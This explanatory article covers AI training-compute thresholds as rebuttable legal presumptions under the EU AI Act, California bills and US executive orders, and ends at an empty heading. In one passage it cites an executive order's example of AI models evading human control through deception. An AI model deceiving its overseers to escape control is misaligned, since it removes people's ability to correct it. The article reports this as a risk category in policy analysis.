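# Training compute thresholds as rebuttable presumptions that trigger AI capability testing

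## What a rebuttable compute presumption is

A rebuttable compute presumption is a legal rule that infers how capable an AI model is from the amount of computation used to train it, and lets the developer show that the inference is wrong. The main example is in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under Article 51, the law presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

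Suppose a company plans a training run of 2.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company should estimate the total before the main run begins and, if the estimate is above the threshold, notify the Commission (the EU's executive) within two weeks. Once the running total passes 10^25, the law presumes that the model matches the most advanced models, although nobody has tested it. From then on, the company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks (large-scale harms specific to the most capable models), report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can dispute the classification when it notifies the Commission, and if the Commission agrees, these extra duties end.

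### What compute shows, and what a test shows

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP per second is the car's speed.

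In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, now an old AI chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 4,400 chips running at full speed for twelve weeks. Raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 changes the exponent by only one, but it lets through training runs nearly ten times larger.

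In a capability evaluation, testers examine the model directly by setting it tasks and recording which ones it can do, including dangerous ones such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or finding and exploiting flaws in software. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out. Heim and Koessler therefore want testers to improve the model before measuring it, for example with fine-tuning (a shorter round of further training). They cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

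A regulator would rather know a model's capabilities than its training compute, because compute is only an indirect sign of danger. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that none of these links is tight. Some models trained with very high compute will be harmless, and some dangerous models will have used little.

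Nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists, and their full range may become clearer only after release, according to *Recital 111* in the European Commission's text (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law). Compute can be known earlier. *Recital 112*, as printed on ai-act-law.eu, justifies early notification on the grounds that companies allocate compute in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

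Some precautions come too late if a regulator waits for test results. A thief can copy a model during training, and according to Recital 112, measures to ensure compliance may be harder to carry out once a company has released a model for anyone to download. A presumption lets the regulator act early on training compute, a crude sign of capability, while allowing better evidence to overrule that sign later.

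### How a legal presumption works

Presumptions are much older than AI law. In many common-law countries, a court will presume that a person is dead if the people who would expect to hear from them have not done so for seven years. Once someone proves this absence (the basic fact), the court accepts the death (the presumed fact) without separate proof. A relative may rebut the presumption by producing a recent letter in the missing person's handwriting.

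In the AI Act, the basic fact is that a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The presumed fact is that the model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model with such capabilities is classified as a model with systemic risk. The compute threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it, but the capabilities that count as high-impact change as the most advanced models improve. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it does not take "high-impact capabilities" to mean a fixed level. If the threshold is not raised as models improve, more and more models will cross it without being among the most advanced, and the right to rebut will matter more than it did when legislators chose the number.

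How much a presumption helps each side depends partly on who has to produce the evidence. The Commission puts that burden on the provider, the company legally responsible for the model. If nobody knows how capable a model is, the provider must therefore meet the duties until it can produce evidence that rebuts the presumption.

The other feature is how strong the rebutting evidence must be. Some presumptions end once the other side offers credible evidence, which reopens the question, while others hold until the other side proves the contrary. The EU rule seems closer to the second, more demanding kind. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, the provider needs "sufficiently substantiated arguments" to demonstrate that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, and the Commission must reject arguments that fall short. In its guidelines, the Commission says that arguments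 against the presumption of high-impact capabilities must "manifestly" call it into question, a word not found in Article 52. Under either wording, showing only that a model might be unremarkable is probably not enough.

### Three rules that can share one number

The phrase "models above 10^26 operations" can appear in three different kinds of law, which discussions of compute thresholds often fail to distinguish. The differences would be clearest if a company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model that failed every dangerous task competent testers set it.

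Under a bright-line definition, training compute alone determines a model's legal status, and no contrary evidence counts. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), takes this form. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations, so even a mediocre model above that threshold is a frontier model. The advantage is certainty, because a company can determine its status by calculating its training compute, and neither it nor the state has to argue about what a benchmark score means.

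When a compute threshold is used as a filter, a company that crosses it must test or report, and what happens next depends on the results. Crossing it implies nothing about the model itself. Pistillo and colleagues recommend treating compute this way, as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim and Koessler point to a precedent outside AI in the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose ecological risk assessments first check whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration and only then move to the full analysis. A company whose model proves mediocre still has to pay for the tests, but the results give the regulator no reason to ask for more.

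A rebuttable presumption goes further than a filter because the law treats the model as highly capable and imposes extra duties on the company immediately. It is less strict than a bright line because the model leaves the regulated class if the company proves that it is mediocre. The company then owes none of the extra duties, including any duty to keep testing.

The best rule for a legislature depends on how burdensome the duties are. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only cheap and provisional requirements, and that costly or final ones should wait for a measure closer to the actual risk. A duty to notify easily meets this standard. A duty to install expensive safeguards meets it only if the company can drop them once they prove unnecessary, and Heim and Koessler accept compute-based precautions on that condition. This seems to be the best argument for making a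 presumption rebuttable, but it holds only if a company with good evidence can, in practice, rebut the presumption in reasonable time.

The AI Act uses its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in two ways. It acts as a filter, because a provider whose model reaches the threshold must evaluate that model. It also lets the provider argue that the model does not belong in the regulated class. Heim and Koessler see the two uses as parts of one process, in which the evaluations may produce evidence that frees the provider from further evaluations.

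The Act's wording does not fully fit that picture. Article 52 requires the provider to present its arguments "with its notification", which may be due before training has begun, when there are no test results. The Commission accepts forecast benchmark scores, for example from an analysis of how smaller models improved with scale. But a forecast is weaker evidence than a test, and the provider still has to meet a high standard. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

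The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk whatever its training compute, so keeping a model under the threshold does not guarantee that it stays out of the class.

### The first thresholds

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Pistillo and colleagues call its compute threshold the first real-world example of a rebuttable compute presumption. The order (Federal Register, 2023) also defined a "dual-use foundation model" by capability, as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks are lowering the barrier to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

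No company can tell from a training plan whether a model will have those abilities. The reporting duty used compute thresholds, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date.

A company above the threshold had to tell the government about training under way or planned, describe how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and share the results of its red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find flaws and dangerous behaviour. Heim and Koessler note that the order required companies only to report red-teaming results, not to do the red-teaming, but that a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible. The order therefore used compute as a filter, and the duties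 it triggered were light. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The EU took longer to reach its threshold. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) traces it back to the Commission's original proposal of April 2021, which regulated uses of AI. The proposal set strict rules for a system that screens job applicants, for example, but not for a spam filter. This scheme was a poor fit for a model that could support thousands of different uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a separate, tiered regime for foundation models. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states settled on a version of it in December 2023, with basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with systemic risk. A model trained with more than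 10^25 FLOP is now presumed to belong in the stricter tier. That tier's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so there has been very little time to test the presumption in practice.

California came close to adopting a much heavier rule. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Pistillo and colleagues report that by the time the bill passed, it covered only models whose training also cost more than $100 million, along with fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, at a rental price they admit was optimistic, so a developer could have crossed the compute threshold without being covered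 by the bill.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down completely and to have a written safety and security protocol in place. These requirements appear in the bill's digest, which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reprinted in *California's SB 1047 AI safety law awaits Gov. Newsom approval* (2024). The Attorney General could have sued developers who broke the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

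The later *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets no compute threshold. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and has the Director of the National Security Agency determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. CIO Dive called the order an about-face and attributed it to the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model. The order starts from capability, which is a better measure than compute, so it doesn't need a presumption. But it also imposes no duty on anyone who is only planning a training run, and it expressly rules out reading its frontier-model provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.

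## Choosing compute as the trigger and setting the number

A legislature that wants a law to cover a training run before there is a model to test must choose a trigger it can measure at that stage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a state working group, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what should receive scrutiny and what officials can measure in practice.

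### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler defend training compute in detail as that compromise. Besides being available early, it is easy to calculate, either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from records of hardware use. It is also hard to evade, because a company that cuts compute without changing its methods will get a weaker model, whereas it could train a model to fail a particular benchmark without making it much less capable. Cloud providers can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also avoids burdening startups and universities. The most important and most disputed feature of compute is that it rises with capability and therefore, to some extent, with risk.

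Two of these advantages are smaller in practice than in theory. Outsiders could check a company's compute figures, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing regimes rely on self-reporting and that none has set up an independent technical check. The cost barrier also falls over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, so a run that costs $70 million today would cost about $35 million in two years.

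They say crude measures should trigger only light and provisional duties. Similarly, the stricter the duties, the higher the threshold should be. A threshold of 10^25 could therefore be sensible for a duty to notify but much too low for a licence. They treat the number as one of five linked choices for a regulator: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric picks out those models, what value of the metric to use, and what the companies above it must do.

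### From compute to danger

The argument first connects compute to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers have found fairly regular curves, called scaling laws, that relate the two, and companies use them to plan training runs. But each curve describes models built in a particular way, and a company with better data or a better design can reach the same loss with less compute.

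Loss predicts capability less reliably than compute predicts loss. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although further scaling partly reversed this. On others, ability seemed to appear suddenly. Some of these jumps come from the scoring method. If an arithmetic test gives credit only for fully correct answers, a model can improve steadily for a long time and still score zero.

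Capability is in turn an uncertain guide to risk. A model that finds flaws in software can help both the people who fix them and those who exploit them. The harm depends on how many attackers there are, what other tools they have, and how well hospitals, banks and governments can withstand an attack, none of which training compute measures.

Compute can be a weak predictor of risk even if the correlation at each of the three steps between them is fairly high. Suppose each correlation is 0.8, the relationships are linear, and each step depends only on the one before. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Nobody has measured the actual correlations, but Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

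### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is changing too fast for any fixed threshold to remain appropriate. She would tolerate a crude proxy if it were stable. Her main evidence comes from a public leaderboard of openly available language models, where the best average score among models with no more than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77% in about two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, a model more than twenty times its size.

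These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they compare models by parameter count rather than compute. Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than a large model trained on little. The leaderboard does show that developers were getting much better performance from models of a given size, through better data, more training, better methods or some combination.

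Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws predict loss, but a regulator needs to know when a model will be able to help someone build a weapon. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while others have improved erratically. Researchers also often fit scaling laws to fewer than a hundred models. Hooker says no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another figure. She also points to the separate threshold of 10^23 that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors.

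Hooker would replace the fixed number with a moving one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combines compute with tests of performance and relevant dangers, and examine roughly the top 5 to 10%. The European Union defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median. Regulators could then predict their workload, and the threshold would adjust as the technology changed. But a company planning a training run could not know whether its model would be examined, because that would depend on test results it did not yet have and on what its competitors released that year.

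### What a filter has to get right

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of compute thresholds. The thresholds serve as a filter that only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look, so they can be less accurate than a final verdict would need to be.

Suppose companies train 200 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and a compute threshold catches 18 of the dangerous models and 40 of the harmless ones. The threshold has caught 90% of the dangerous models, but only 31% of the 58 models it caught are dangerous. Imposing heavy duties on the basis of compute alone would be indefensible, since the duties would be unnecessary for more than two thirds of those models. But the threshold still works rather well for choosing which models to test. Testers have to examine 58 models instead of 200, and a model above the threshold is about three times as likely to be dangerous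 as one picked at random. Among the 142 models below it, about one in seventy is dangerous.

However, the reply addresses only false alarms. Testing can later clear the 40 models that were flagged unnecessarily, but nobody is obliged to test the two dangerous models that fell below the threshold. If small models become more dangerous, as Hooker expects, more dangerous models will fall below it, and better testing above the threshold won't catch them. A threshold can therefore be quite inaccurate and still work as a filter, as long as most of its errors are false alarms.

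### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Defenders of compute thresholds could once point out that frontier language models were consistently the ones trained with the most compute, a pattern described in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. This changed in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, a frontier model that was not trained with the most compute.

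*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each earlier full generation, according to Epoch AI. These compute figures are outside estimates, because OpenAI has not published its own.

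This happened because of how OpenAI divided the work between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In post-training, developers refine it, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Until recently, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training far more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that these techniques could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a developer cuts spending on pre-training from $200 million to $20 million and still spends $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI bases the tenfold figure on limited data and says it varies between benchmarks.

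Extra compute still seems to help. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow looks at eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, before its methods could have changed much. Their benchmark scores rise with compute, and GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, does at least as well as that trend predicts. Compute seems to be a good guide to capability among models built by the same methods, but a much poorer one when the methods differ. A regulator, however, has to compare models from companies that use different methods.

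The size of the error affects which threshold to choose. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the trend of hundredfold increases between generations, which implies roughly 10^25 for GPT-4. On these rough figures, many of the best models of 2025 fell between 10^25 and 10^26, and GPT-4.5 was near 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 could therefore have caught GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, which was better at coding, while a threshold of 10^25 would more probably have caught both.

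Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this in 2024. They suggested that regulators might set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements in post-training, but doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. A tenfold saving in compute would use up that entire margin.

The gap may not last. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pre-training compute. But developers can also raise performance without a larger training run by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could let a model below the threshold match models above it, although the gains level off without further research. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that no existing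 regime attaches duties to this later computation, but still considers training compute a useful first screen.

### Other triggers

The obvious alternative is to use capability itself as the trigger. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop a definition based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question. Capability scores indicate danger more directly than compute does, but they do not exist before training, and outsiders may have to repeat the tests to check them. A capability trigger also gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous results, since finding one would bring them under the law. A compute presumption removes that reason, because the company is already covered and needs evidence to get out, but it tempts the company to test gently and report that the model is weak.

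Effective compute is meant to combine the two measures by adjusting training compute for better algorithms. If a new method needs only a quarter of the computation to reach the same performance, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations with that method counts as 2 × 10^26. The result depends on the measure of performance used, and checking it may require access to a company's trade secrets. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is promising but advise regulators not to use it yet.

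User numbers are easier to count. The EU's Digital Services Act already singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, and the AI Act lists the number of users among the criteria for designating a model. A model with many users can do more damage when it fails. But companies learn the figure only after release, and it is little help in judging the risk from a model that someone steals before then.

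A more radical proposal, from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), is to regulate the large companies that build AI models rather than sort the models. Its illustrative wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with financial regulation, where products change quickly and the rules often depend on the size of the institution.

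They were responding partly to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. Under their rule, the model's compute would not matter. No one would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, since a company could report on all its models at regular intervals. The law could also cover dangers that don't come from a model itself, such as an employee who sabotages security systems or a foreign government that steals a valuable algorithm.

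OpenAI's spending supports the argument that companies are steadier targets than models. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even as the compute for its flagship model probably fell. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which a count of the compute in one model's training run would largely leave out.

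A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related firms as one. They worry more that dangerous capabilities could spread to firms well behind the frontier, and admit that they have no very good answer to this. Under their trigger, a company could rebut the presumption that the law applies by proving that it spent less than $1 billion, but not by proving that one of its models is harmless. The law could still require capability tests, but their results would no longer determine whether it applied.

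The table compares these options. The ratings for the first four come from Heim and Koessler, who call them a first pass, and the entries for company spending are based on the proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan.

| Trigger | When a regulator can know it | How easily outsiders can check it | How closely it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Easily in principle | Medium |
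| Capability scores | During or after training | With some difficulty | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | During or after training | With some difficulty | Medium to high |
| Number of users | Usually after release | With some difficulty | High for some risks, low for others |
| Company spending | Before training, from budgets and accounts | From financial records, if the law defines the spending clearly | Tracks the company, whichever model is dangerous |

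Only compute and company spending are available before training begins, and only compute is specific to a particular model. That is a good reason to start with compute, but it does not rule out a second trigger for companies or models that a compute threshold misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves consider mixed designs, such as a law that regulates all risky activities by any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations.

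### Choosing between 10^25 and 10^26

Any fixed compute threshold involves a tradeoff between misses and false alarms. The example of 200 invented models illustrates this tradeoff when the same companies face a lower and a higher threshold as well as the original one.

| Threshold | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught | Share of caught models that are dangerous |
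|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 19 | 1 | 80 | 19% |
| Original | 18 | 2 | 40 | 31% |
| Higher | 12 | 8 | 10 | 55% |

Moving from the higher threshold to the original one catches six more dangerous models but also flags 30 more harmless ones, or five false alarms for each miss avoided. Moving from the original threshold to the lower one avoids only one more miss and adds 40 false alarms. The original threshold is therefore the best of the three if a miss does between five and 40 times as much harm as a false alarm.

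Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If companies with harmless models can rebut the presumption quickly, and this makes each false alarm a quarter as bad, a miss becomes 80 times as bad as a false alarm, and the lower threshold becomes the best choice. A law that allows quick rebuttal can therefore set a lower threshold than one that doesn't.

This reasoning fits the difference between the EU's rebuttable threshold of 10^25 and California's bright-line threshold of 10^26, though it may not explain how legislators chose those figures. The EU's duties are also fairly heavy, which under Heim and Koessler's rule favors a higher number.

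The proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of possible international AI agreements, follow the same rule more plainly. Three of them set one threshold for licensing or monitoring and another, a hundred times higher, for prohibition. But one would start regulating at 10^22 operations and the other two at 10^25.

When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, frontier models took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train. A threshold of 10^25 therefore covered the most advanced models then available, which suits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. It also left room for the kind of post-training improvement that produced GPT-5. The 10^26 threshold was aimed at the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody had yet seen.

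The main argument for a threshold of 10^26 operations is that it focuses regulators' attention on a few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls it an emerging standard and notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This advantage is shrinking. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26. On that forecast, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would only roughly halve the number of models covered.

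Neither number has the scientific backing that Hooker asks for, but regulators could begin to supply it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using capability evaluations to calibrate the compute threshold. Regulators could test models from different companies, trained with different amounts of compute, to see at what level dangerous abilities begin to appear. They would have to repeat the tests whenever training methods changed as much as they did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

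## Counting a model's training compute

A threshold of 10^25 operations is useful only if a company can tell whether a model exceeds it. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, there was no standard way of measuring training compute. The European Commission described two methods in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines, one based on the chips that do the training and one on the model's design. Companies may use any other method that is accurate enough.

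### Two ways to estimate the total

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the time they run in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, or a weighted average if the company uses several kinds of chip. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieve, which is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

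Suppose a company trains a model on 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP (989 trillion operations) per second, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 16,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^18 operations per second. That is about 5.5 × 10^23 a day. The run passes 10^25 operations after about 18 days and 10^26 after about 183.

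The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each training token, the computer makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. For many language models, this gives a simple formula:

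C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The 16,000 chips in the first example would need about 69 days to train the model.

The two methods should give similar answers. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft, applied both to a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The formula gave 1.98 × 10^22 operations and the hardware records gave 2.1 × 10^22, a difference of about 6%.

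The formula can greatly overstate the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 9 × 10^25 operations, but training takes only about 4.5 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. The draft avoided this error by defining P as the number of parameters active in each pass. The final version defines P as the total number of parameters, but the Commission recommends the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters every time. For other designs, a company can multiply the number of passes by the number of operations in each pass.

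The weak point of the hardware method is utilisation, especially for outsiders. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI had to assume 15 to 35% for pre-training. If an outsider knows only that the 16,000 chips spent 40 days on pre-training, that range puts the total between 8.2 × 10^24 and 1.9 × 10^25 operations. Records of chip use can therefore expose a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten, but they may not settle a dispute about a model near the threshold unless they also show utilisation.

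The Commission counts every arithmetic operation equally, whatever its precision. Many chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits, but companies cannot lower the count this way.

### What goes into the count

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives the following examples of compute that does and doesn't count.

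| Activity | Counted? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Includes all compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Includes samples the company discards |
| Training weights that the company merges or builds on | Yes | Applies when a company combines models or starts from an existing one |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | Companies may be unable to tell it from other public data |
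| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | Applies even if the parent is the same model |
| Training auxiliary models | No | Includes reward models, which score another model's answers |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Covers the recomputation of intermediate results |

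Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

A count that excludes research omits the experiments that used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. But including them would be difficult, because one experiment may improve several later models, and the company would have to divide that experiment's compute among them.

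Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger parent. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model above generates 10 trillion tokens of private data, and the company uses the best half to train a 20-billion-parameter student. Training the student takes about 6 × 10^23 operations. Generating the data needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, but still takes about 8.1 × 10^24 operations. The student's total is about 8.7 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Adding the parent's own training would raise it to about 4.7 × 10^25.

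Some law-firm summaries describe this rule differently. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) states that companies must take the original model's compute into account when they distil it, but the Commission's annex expressly says they need not include the compute used to train the original. The confusion may come from another passage, in which the Commission treats a provider's later versions of its own model, including distilled ones, as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, a distilled model could share the original's legal status even though its compute total excludes the original's. The annex does not explain how to reconcile the two passages.

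### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider's best judgement is that the true total is within 30% of the reported figure. For a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. A provider could therefore honestly report a figure below the 10^25 threshold for a model that is above it. This can happen with any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25.

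The margin allows for error but does not raise the threshold, so a company whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 cannot subtract 30% and treat the model as exempt. It also has to document its assumptions and uncertainties. If the first estimate is below 10^25, the company must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total crosses the threshold. A model at 9 × 10^24 could cross it with less than two more days of training on the 16,000 chips.

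Heim and Koessler did not think the exact method of measurement was critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 30% error equals about ten weeks' growth. Regulators therefore have a good reason not to demand great precision, but an error of that size can still determine whether a company near the threshold has the extra duties.

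### Modifying another company's model

Many companies build on models that others have trained. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these companies take on a provider's duties only in exceptional circumstances. Under the guidelines, they do so if their modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

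A third of the 405-billion-parameter model's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Because the number of parameters stays the same, the formula implies that a company would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion more tokens to use that much compute, a third of the original number. A relative limit therefore allows the same proportion of additional training for large and small models, whereas a fixed limit would allow much less additional training on a large model.

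If the company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model carries systemic risk, and otherwise about 3.3 × 10^22, a third of the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Without a known or estimated figure for the original compute, a company modifying the 405-billion-parameter model would face a limit about a quarter as high.

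A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a model that carries systemic risk becomes the provider of a new model, which the law also presumes to have high-impact capabilities. The company must notify the Commission and meet all the extra duties. If the original model does not carry systemic risk, the company needs to document only its changes.

The final guidelines seem to leave a small gap between the one-third rule and the 10^25 threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and adds 2.5 × 10^24. The addition is less than a third of the original, so the company would not normally become a provider, but the total is now 1.05 × 10^25. The European Commission's draft covered this case with a separate test based on the sum, but the final section on modifiers does not include that test. The gap affects only original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24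 and 10^25 operations, because bringing a smaller model over the threshold requires adding more than a third of its original compute.

A more serious weakness is that a modification can be important even if it uses much less than a third of the original compute. DLA Piper reports seeing institutions quickly change the capabilities of openly available models in important ways by fine-tuning them with fairly little data. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could find a significant change below it, but a company would have trouble predicting when.

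When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the limit, but at least one now appears to have done so by a wide margin. In May 2026, the software company Cursor released Composer 2.5, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor says on its product page, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards.

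If the remaining 15% is the original model's compute, Cursor used nearly six times as much, and a third as much would have been enough to make it a provider. If the original model took more than 1.5 × 10^24 operations, the finished model's total would also exceed 10^25. These are inferences from a single percentage, and Cursor may not have counted compute as the Commission does. The Commission would also have to decide that a model trained mainly for coding is general-purpose.

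### The dispute over post-training

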